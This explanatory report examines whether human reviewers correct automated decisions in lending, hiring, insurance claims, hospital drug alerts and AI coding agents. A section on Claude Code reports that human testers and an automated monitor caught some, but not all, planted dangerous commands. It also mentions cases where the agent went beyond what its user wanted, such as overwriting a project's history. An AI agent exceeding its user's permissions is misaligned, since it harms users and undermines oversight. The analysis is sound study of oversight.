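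A loan officer's pay can undo the benefit of what he knows. If he earns $41 for each loan and loses $200 of bonus when one defaults, he gains from approving any applicant whose risk of default is below about 20%, more than twice the lender's break-even point. If defaults cost him nothing, he gains from every loan he can get approved.

| Decision | What the person knew | Reward for lending | Result |
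|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers, little-known firms | Dealings with the customer | A sale, if the customer pays | Discretion reduced late payment |
| Suppliers, contested firms | Dealings with the customer | A sale that a rival might take | Discretion increased late payment |
| Car underwriters | Probably little beyond the file | $41 a contract, plus pay for performance | Staff did worse than the machine |
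| European bank | Perhaps something, but the changes didn't predict repayment | Bonus for volume, whatever happened later | More defaults |
| Colombian committees | A visit to the business | Bonus that fell with defaults | Committees decided more cases when they had a score, at no cost in defaults |

An override therefore helps when the person has information the model lacks and little incentive to approve bad loans. The person can still have a stake in approval, since the suppliers and the committees both gained from lending and did well. A reward for approval does the most damage when the person keeps it even after the borrower defaults.

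The five rows differ in many ways besides knowledge and pay, so the comparison can only suggest this explanation. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested it within one company, a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. The lender let people decide alone until 2020 and then let an AI decide alone, according to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation of the research. Since mid-2023, loan officers have made the decisions after seeing the AI's recommendation. They added more to profits when they used more "soft" information, meaning facts that are hard to put into a database, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. The evidence comes from loan records, so other differences between the loans may explain part of these results.

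A model can also lack information because the world has changed. Khoei asks why some car lenders still rely mainly on human underwriters despite automation's many advantages. One possible reason is that a model trained on ordinary years had no data on the COVID-19 shutdowns, while an underwriter could read that the applicant's employer had closed.

Officers may still fail to use what they know. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when urged to question the AI's recommendations. But officers need to know what a recommendation is based on to question it well, and people don't always want that information.

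Alex Chan of Harvard Business School asked participants to award a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 to one of two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had rated a high risk. *Explanations on Mute*, from the school's AI Institute, reports that about 80% chose to see the risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when offered one. Participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were more eager to see the ratings and more likely to avoid the explanations, especially if the explanations might involve race or gender. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, that difference almost vanished.

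In a second experiment, the AI rated a borrower a high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said what they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the rating, participants now had grounds to reject the rating. Yet the amount they would pay fell by about 26%, and it rose only when Chan led them through this reasoning.

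The participants played the part of loan officers, and professionals may do better. But a professional who knows about the hospital stay would also have to check whether the missed payments caused the low score before he could tell whether the applicant's letter is a reason to override it.

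## Does a human decision-maker correct a biased tool? Evidence from hiring

The main argument for human review in hiring is that it guards against discrimination. If a program marks women down, the recruiter who reads its recommendations is expected to notice and correct them.

Detecting bias in a hiring tool is harder than catching a wrong income figure, which a loan officer can do by checking one applicant's payslip. A recruiter who sees that a program ranked one man above one woman can't tell from their two files whether it favours men. If he favours men himself, he also has little reason to look further.

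### A biased model and a fair one

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this defence with 1,411 banking and human resources (HR) professionals in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers needed applicants whose performance they knew, so they first gave 528 members of the public two tasks. In one, people added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a small loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back.

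The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Their pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had done, or how much that person had repaid.

About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw grades from a biased model, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers told the two groups with a model which kind they had, and warned those with the biased model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

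Professionals followed the biased model as readily as the fair one, though they didn't follow either very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But this was enough to change who got the jobs and loans. Professionals working alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, while with the biased model, Italians did worse than when professionals decided alone.

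The team's two accounts differ on how much the biased model changed decisions about women. The conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, finds that the model turned a preference for women into discrimination against them. The longer report finds that it reduced the preference for women overall, with a clear reversal among male professionals. In both, choices moved in the direction of the model's bias.

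The professionals would have earned more by following the models:

| Average result | Biased model | Fair model | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid per 100 lent, professionals' choices | 109.8 | 107.2 | 109.1 |
| Repaid per 100 lent, model's choices | 119.8 | 114.9 | – |
| Sums completed, professionals' choices | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Sums completed, model's choices | 64.8 | 61.2 | – |

Without a model, the professionals picked applicants no better than chance. The models' lead is probably exaggerated, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 people.

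The biased model also picked better performers than the fair one, because gender and nationality helped predict performance in this group. EU law generally forbids employers to select people on either ground, but an employer who looks only at results would have a reason to leave the bias in place, and so would a reviewer whose pay depends on results.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. They often overrode the models, but partly to favor applicants they preferred, such as those from their own country. An employer therefore can't assume from a high override rate that its recruiters are correcting discrimination. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted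 clearer guidance on when to override the models.

Removing gender from the model improved equal treatment more than having a professional review the biased model did. It didn't remove the nationality bias, which came from the professionals themselves. The researchers recommend checking both the final decisions and the overrides for bias, because testing the model alone would miss any bias its users add.

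### Shortlists that favoured one race

An American experiment looked more like ordinary recruitment than a task of adding up numbers does, although the people screening candidates weren't recruiters. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people online and had them choose candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner.

In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All four were men with similar qualifications. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked him.

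Participants did the first round without AI. In the other three, they saw recommendations that the researchers had written to look like an AI's. One set was neutral and recommended one white and one non-white candidate. Another had a moderate bias based on how three real language models had ranked similar CVs. The last was severely biased and recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

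Because participants had to pick three people, they always ended up with more of one race. The table shows how often white candidates were in the majority, according to the researchers' statistical model:

| Recommendations | Better-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
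| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, or with neutral advice, participants showed no significant preference for either group. With moderately biased advice, they reproduced the bias almost exactly. Wilson, quoted in HR Dive, said people accept an AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". That seems to understate how readily people accept bias, because participants mostly went along with lists that left out every candidate of one race.

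The 90% figure overstates how strongly people favoured white candidates, because it includes anyone who accepted both recommended white candidates and added one Black candidate. If participants did this 90% of the time, and picked two Black candidates and one white candidate the rest of the time, each white candidate would have had a 95% chance of an interview and each Black candidate a 55% chance, which is still a large gap between equally qualified people.

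Participants here followed the AI far more than the European professionals did. One likely reason is that the candidates were equally good, so the recommendation was the easiest way to tell them apart. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in income, education and age, and they had their own views about which of these mattered.

### What reduced the effect

Some participants took an implicit association test before they saw the CVs. People taking this test sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and their speed indicates how readily they link a race with high or low status. Employers often use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Participants who took the test first were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, such as Black candidates for better-paid jobs.

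This is weak evidence that the training works. Task order had a statistically significant effect overall, but no comparison between particular groups was significant. The shift also appeared across all rounds combined, so it doesn't show that the test made people better at resisting the AI.

Distrusting the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who thought its recommendations were good or important tended to make more biased choices. But even among those who called the recommendations poor, severe bias in favour of non-white candidates for better-paid jobs lowered the chance of choosing a majority of white candidates by about 45 percentage points. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

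Participants also had little chance to discover the bias. Each saw only one severely biased list, which a fair program could have produced. If a program picked two of four equally good candidates at random, both would be of the same race one time in three. Five lists in a row that recommended only the white pair would happen by chance about once in 7,800 times, so anyone who compared them would see that something was wrong. A manager who fills one vacancy a year will never make that comparison, but the employer can, using its own records.

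### Managers who overrode a job test

Neither experiment involved real jobs. The best-known evidence on overrides in actual hiring comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), which studied what happened when 15 American-based and international employers introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. The employers filled similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call centre work. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they liked.

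The median worker in these jobs left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training, so employers badly wanted to hire people who would stay. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter.

Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often managers went against the test, which rated applicants green (best), yellow or red. For each person hired, they counted one exception for every applicant with a better rating who was not hired. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose ten greens and five yellows apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two yellows and one green. Nine greens are left without a job, so each yellow hire counts as nine exceptions, for a total of 18. Hiring three yellows would have made 30, the maximum, so the manager's exception rate is 60%. The average in the study was 22%.

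When one manager's exception rate was about ten percentage points higher than another's, the workers he hired stayed 6% to 7% less time, even when the two hired at the same location from similar applicants. This is the opposite of what we would expect if managers made exceptions because they knew something useful about an applicant.

A manager might have made exceptions because that month's green applicants were weak. To check, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired later. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellows, but that difference could be due to chance. Managers also didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays to get faster workers, since the firms that measured output saw no clear gain from exceptions.

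The researchers couldn't see job offers, so some exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned the job down. The result held when they looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. The result may not apply to skilled work, where an interview can reveal more, or to managers who supervise the people they hire, which the managers in this study mostly didn't do.

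Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers were often biased or mistaken. By "bias" they mean any preference the firm doesn't share, such as a manager's preference for people with the same hobbies. Their study is good evidence that overrides in this kind of hiring tend to make results worse for the employer, but it can't show whether they made hiring more or less fair, because the researchers didn't test whether exceptions favoured one race or sex.

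### When a better tool gets less attention

Recruiters may also put in less effort as their tools improve. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, explains why with a model. Suppose a correct decision is worth $10 to a recruiter, and reading the whole CV always reveals the right answer but takes $2 of effort. If the AI is right 75% of the time, following it blindly is worth $7.50 and reading is worth $8, so he reads. At 85%, following it blindly is worth $8.50, so he stops reading. The share of correct decisions then falls from 100% to 85%, even though the AI has improved.

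In Dell'Acqua's full model, the AI's predictions are more certain for some candidates than for others, and a better AI leaves fewer candidates uncertain enough for the recruiter to review. The model assumes that this review always gives the right answer, which he acknowledges is unrealistic. Without that assumption the loss would be smaller, though a careless recruiter could still cancel out part of the AI's improvement.

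He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software job that needed strong mathematics. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew who was good at mathematics. The recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Some worked without AI, and the others had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time. He told them how accurate their AI was.

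Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application, as did those with the 85% AI. Those with the 75% AI spent roughly ten seconds more and were much less likely to follow its advice. This is good evidence that people pay more attention to a tool they trust less.

The evidence that the extra attention led to better decisions is much weaker. Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. The difference between the two AIs could easily be due to chance. It was borderline significant on a second measure that gave more credit for confident correct answers.

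In *Human-AI collaboration*, Jason Collins (2024) instead takes these figures as a reason to remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. If the recruiters had accepted all of the 85% AI's advice, they would have been right 85% of the time, so their changes lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Collins also doubts that another experiment would find the same difference in accuracy, and points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in percentage.

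Recruiters using the 85% accurate AI followed it about 74% of the time and were right about 74% of the time, which implies they caught about half of its errors and overturned about a fifth of its correct recommendations. At those rates, review would improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 30% of the time.

Collins's remedy works for accuracy, but it would not correct any discrimination in the AI. Dell'Acqua's mechanism is still a concern, because a program can be accurate overall and wrong about a small group. Suppose it is right about 95% of applicants overall but only half of those returning to work after several years of caring for children. Its good overall record would encourage recruiters to stop reading CVs, including those from this group, where reading would help most.

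### Red, amber and green in one process

Participants in these experiments had to make a choice about every candidate or pair, but managers with hundreds of applications often don't look at them all. That helps to explain the finding in the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* that many employers probably automate decisions without realising it. The finding is based on what more than 30 employers told the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026.

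The employers typically used "fit" scores, which a program calculated from written answers or skills tests. A hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected people for the next stage, and the employers counted this as human involvement. But the regulator often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, software rates each job candidate red, amber or green, and a manager can open every candidate's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them.

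A green candidate faces a hard gate, because he can't go further until the manager has considered his answers and approved him. A red candidate's rejection is in effect fully automated, because the manager clicks without weighing anything up, which fails the UK test of meaningful involvement. What happens to an amber candidate may depend on how busy the manager is that day. All three applied for the same job through the same process, and the log records a human decision in every case.

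Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the software rates 100 green, 300 amber and 600 red. If the hiring manager reads all the greens and a third of the ambers, the software alone has decided the other 800 cases. She may well spot a green candidate who can't do the job. But if the software wrongly rated 40 good candidates red because of a career break, she will find none of them, however fair-minded she is.

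Her review therefore protects the employer from bad hires much better than it protects applicants from discrimination, which was the reason for having it.

The ICO lets employers either make sure that someone properly considers every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards. The second option is more honest than having someone glance at each candidate, and could better protect rejected candidates who appeal.

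The findings come from employers who volunteered to talk to the ICO, which stresses that it didn't carry out an audit. Employers with something to hide probably didn't volunteer, so the problem could be worse elsewhere. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

The US case *Mobley v. Workday* concerns the liability of a company that makes hiring software. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let applicants aged 40 and over pursue age discrimination claims together, but did not decide whether Workday's tools had discriminated.

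### AI interviews and human decisions

In all these cases, a person reacted to a score or a recommendation. In a large field experiment, the AI instead gathered information and people made the judgment. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

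Human recruiters evaluated every interview, along with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had forecast that the AI interviews would do worse.

The recruiters seem to have made more offers because they found more suitable people among similar applicants, not because they had become less strict. The number of people who started work and the number still in the job after 30 days rose by almost the same proportion, so people hired after an AI interview were about as likely to stay as those hired after a human one.

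In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe the AI as a technology for collecting information. That fits the evidence from lending, where people did best when they had facts that the model lacked. Here the AI gave recruiters more information but no recommendation that they could approve without scrutiny or override out of pride. However, the results come from one firm and one kind of job, and they don't show whether the AI treated all groups of applicants equally. A voice agent could have raised the total number of good hires even if it misheard some regional accents.

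eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants chose the AI interviewer when given the choice, although technical faults disrupted about 7% of its interviews. Recruiters took about twice as long to review notes from an AI interview as from a human one. An employer that adopted this arrangement would save the time its recruiters spend interviewing, but they would spend more time reviewing notes.

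## What happens when cases arrive faster than people can review them

The catch rates measured in medicine and hiring came from people who looked at every case the researchers gave them. An automated system can easily produce more decisions than its reviewers can read, and they can't catch errors in cases they never open.

### Sixty cases an hour and four reviewers

Suppose the lender asks four officers to check only whether the model read each applicant's documents correctly, and each check takes five minutes. Each officer can review 12 cases an hour, so the four of them can review 48. If 60 cases arrive every hour, the backlog grows by 12 cases an hour.

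The officers work in order of arrival. A case that arrives after t hours has 12t cases ahead of it, so it waits 12t ÷ 48 hours, or a quarter of t. If the review window is two hours, cases start to miss it once the system has been running for eight hours, when the backlog reaches 96. From then on the officers review 48 of every 60 cases, and one in five goes unreviewed. Depending on the timeout default, those applicants either get a loan without review or get no loan.

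The officers could keep up by cutting each review from five minutes to four, but they might miss more errors. If five-minute reviews catch 40% of the errors in the cases officers open, and a fifth of cases are never opened, the officers catch 32% of all errors. Four-minute reviews of every case are better only if they catch more than that. The lender could also choose which fifth to skip, for example by letting through the decisions its model is most confident about, instead of leaving that to the order of arrival.

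### Missed windows below full capacity

Cases also lapse even when reviewers have enough time on average, because applications arrive at uneven intervals and some take longer to check than others. An officer can't use a quiet half-hour to review files that haven't arrived yet, so a queue forms when several arrive together.

For one reviewer, queueing theory gives a simple formula. Let m be the number of cases she can review in an hour, a the number that arrive in an hour and T the review window in hours. If arrivals and review times are both random, the chance that she doesn't finish a case within the window is:

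exp(−(m − a) × T)

Here exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The table shows results for a reviewer who can handle 12 cases an hour and has a one-hour window.

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of her capacity | Average time to a decision | Chance of missing the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 0.2% |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 5% |
| 10.8 | 90% | 50 minutes | 30% |
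| 11.4 | 95% | 100 minutes | 55% |

When a reviewer is busy 90% of the time, nearly a third of her cases miss the window. To keep that share below 1%, she could take only about 7.4 cases an hour, or 62% of her capacity.

If four such reviewers share one queue, each still working at 90% of capacity, only about 1% of cases miss the window, because a case stuck behind a slow file can go to someone else. Review times usually vary less than the formula assumes, which makes lapses rarer, but applications often bunch together at certain hours, which has the opposite effect.

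### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

An institution can review every case on time by making the reviews very short. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work. At five minutes each, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 70 doctors working full time for those two months.

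Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It checks each test or treatment against a list of the conditions Cigna will cover it for. If the patient's condition isn't on the list, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said signing 50 took about ten seconds. Every month, Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases.

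Cigna's doctors had more cases to review because review had become cheaper, not because claims had suddenly flooded in. According to former executives, a denial that went through a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests. Once a denial took a second, denying those claims saved money. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list of tests reviewed this way. It estimated that it would turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, and it added the test.

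Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who did was a doctor. Cigna had refused to cover his $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, and an outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody is denied care. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", and InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes the company describing PxDx as an industry-standard review that doesn't use AI. Cigna may well be right about the software, but a doctor who signs without reading the case hasn't reviewed it.

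Patients who sued in July 2023 had insurance plans that said a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The judge held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) that a plan with this wording doesn't let an algorithm decide, even if a medical director "pushes the button". He wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't oversee the algorithm either.

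The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he assumed the patients' account was true. He dismissed parts of the suit, including three patients' challenges to PxDx, because those patients had no evidence against Cigna's statement that it hadn't used PxDx on their claims. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a common difficulty in such lawsuits. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, with a similar case under way in Connecticut. The trial was set for 30 November 2027.

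### Silence as evidence of fraud

Deadlines can also apply to the person whose case it is. According to a federal appeals court's 2019 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, Michigan's MIDAS system gave people ten days to answer fraud questionnaires, which often went to mailboxes that nobody checked. If someone didn't reply, the system could find them guilty of fraud on that basis.

Silence is evidence of fraud only if guilty people are more likely to stay silent than innocent ones. Suppose that 10% of the people MIDAS flagged had committed fraud, and that 70% of the guilty and 60% of the innocent didn't answer the agency's questionnaire. About 11.5% of those who didn't answer would then have committed fraud, up from 10% of everyone flagged. The agency learned almost nothing from the silence, but it could close those cases without paying anyone to review them. Sending every unanswered questionnaire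 to a caseworker would have been fairer, but it would have created a queue.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

For years, hospital software has interrupted doctors too often with warnings that a prescription may be dangerous, for example because two drugs interact. Here the doctor makes the decision and the software checks it, so overriding an alert means dismissing the warning. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%.

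Even careful doctors may have a high override rate. The same review describes a medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts for each patient admitted, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor with perfect judgment would have dismissed about 44 of the 48. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so doctors may also dismiss some of the four alerts that matter.

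The medical centre withdrew its system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, and doctors were more accepting of the new version. If the redesign kept all four important alerts, one in three alerts would now be important, up from one in twelve.

Doctors can keep paying attention to alerts that are specific enough. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%, and the rate hardly changed between 2020 and 2024. They accepted 96% of the alerts for patients who hadn't taken one of these drugs before, but only 40% for those who had. That difference looks more like judgment than fatigue, because a doctor might reasonably think a patient who had tolerated the drug could take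 it again.

The form of an alert also seems to matter. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a study of one hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. The gap partly reflects how serious the problems were, because the hospital used different types of alert for different problems. But of more than 52,000 reminders, only 517 stopped a prescription. The rest seem to have achieved little, and they may have taught doctors to ignore reminders.

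### Approving an AI agent's commands

Software developers who use AI agents face similar interruptions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users by default to approve commands before it ran them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most are probably harmless, so approving nearly all of them might be right.

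Anthropic paid for a study of whether 1,053 professional testers would stop a harmful command while working on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved.

The testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. An automated check, in which a separate AI model screens each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Unlike the radiologists in breast screening, the testers added almost nothing to what the software caught. They stopped only six commands that the check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89% to 89.6%.

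The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's catch rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers with long sessions may have differed in other ways. Fewer requests might have prevented the decline, but something else must explain why testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands at the start.

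The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, since a mistake couldn't damage anything they cared about. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and benefits if users are willing to let it run for longer. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constantly asking people to click "OK" won't keep them safe, but notes that the check still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

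The study counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check would block safe ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the check, reports tests of both. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of 10,000 actions from ordinary use by Anthropic's employees. A slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first stage flags, cut this to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, which Anthropic accepted in return for fewer interruptions.

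That 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, so the true figure could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. A user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change, for example, hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

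On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

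That advice still makes sense after a study in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, because someone who checks one important change a week, and knows what it could break, is in a much better position than a tester answering a fiftieth request. The automated check also doesn't always replace careful review. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and for those users almost any working check would be an improvement.

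### When more review lets more through

If each request makes a reviewer a little worse at judging the next one, sending her more cases can make the whole system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows this with a simulation. The reviewer starts out perfect. After K reviews, her catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. For review number n, once n is greater than K:

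catch rate = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (n − K))

If K is 25, she catches every dangerous command up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 commands, 10 of them dangerous, and software ranks them by risk. The riskiest 10 include four dangerous commands, and the riskiest 50 include nine. The table shows how many dangerous commands would get through on average if K is 25 and the dangerous commands are spread evenly among those the reviewer sees.

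| Commands sent to the reviewer | Dangerous, never sent | Dangerous, sent but missed | Total let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Sending the reviewer half the commands is safest. Sending all of them lets through twice as many dangerous commands as sending half, because the reviewer is tired by the time she reaches many of them.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 deliberately difficult commands. With K at 25, the best policy was to send the reviewer 64% of the commands, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer checked every command. With K at 50, the best policy was to send 72%, which let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the reviewer checked every command.

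The simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way, so it can't show that they do. Turan calls for a study with real people. Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, but they started at 17%, not 100%.

The result also depends on how well the software ranks the commands. If it chose them at random, reviewing everything would let the fewest dangerous commands through, because each extra review would still catch some on average. In the example, reviewing 50 random commands would let through about 5.7 dangerous ones, compared with 4.4 when she reviews all 100. An organisation therefore needs evidence that its software can identify dangerous cases before it uses fatigue as a reason to review fewer.

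### Ways to reduce the load

The simplest remedy is to ask for fewer and larger approvals. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command, but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe one because they would rather do the work differently. Larger requests also take longer to read. If the summary of a 20-step plan leaves out the step that deletes a database, a user who approves the plan also approves the deletion without seeing it.

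Organisations can also limit how many cases a reviewer gets. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers, because otherwise the limit only makes the queue longer.

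There is little evidence for any particular limit on a reviewer's workload. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. But some of the data were self-reported, and nurses with more alerts may also have had busier shifts.

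The review window has to be longer than a competent review takes. If it isn't, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues, an organisation should either let the system act within limits a person has set in advance or not automate the action. The window also has to cover the time a case waits before review. For the reviewer at 90% of capacity, who needs five minutes per case, it would have to be nearly four hours to keep missed cases below 1%.

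Planted errors can show whether a lighter load would help. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing the share of known errors reviewers catch when they have plenty of time with the share they catch under their normal load. If the lender's officers catch 50% with plenty of time and 20% on an ordinary day, hiring more officers or sending them fewer cases should help. If they catch 20% either way, the lender should look instead at their training or at what their screens show them. Anthropic's study shows that such a test is practical with more than a thousand people, but it didn't include a group with unlimited time.

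Both Ghanem and Reid et al. recommend these measures but have not tested them. In hospitals, tiered alerts and software that suppresses unhelpful alerts have worked in single-site studies, but those results are weak evidence of how well they would work elsewhere.

Ghanem also hypothesises that, at high volumes, letting the system act within fixed limits and checking a sample of its actions afterwards would catch a larger share of errors than approving every action. Ghanem would consider this refuted if reviewers' catch rates held steady as volume rose. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits the hypothesis, but nobody seems to have compared the two methods directly.

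Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 50 of them harmful. A tired reviewer who checks every action and catches 5% of the harmful ones would stop 2.5 on average. A careful auditor who reads a random 100 actions and catches 60% of the harmful ones in that sample would find three on average. But the auditor finds them after the harm has happened, so the audit is better only if someone can undo the actions or if the findings lead to a fix that prevents more harmful actions.

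### Signs of overload

Reid and colleagues list several measures that organisations should track, and Ghanem proposes a similar set. Each can mislead when used alone.

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest open case | It keeps rising | It stays low if reviewers rush |
| Time spent on each case | It falls below what a competent review takes | A reviewer can leave a file open without reading it |
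| Cases that lapse unopened | The number grows | It shows the problem late |
| Overrides | Too few for the system's known error rate | Wrong overrides also count |
| Planted errors caught | The share falls as the load rises | Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases |

A reviewer who never overrides a system known to make mistakes probably isn't reviewing its decisions. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer catches 40% of its errors, the reviewer should correct about six decisions in 300. The chance of correcting none is about 0.2%.

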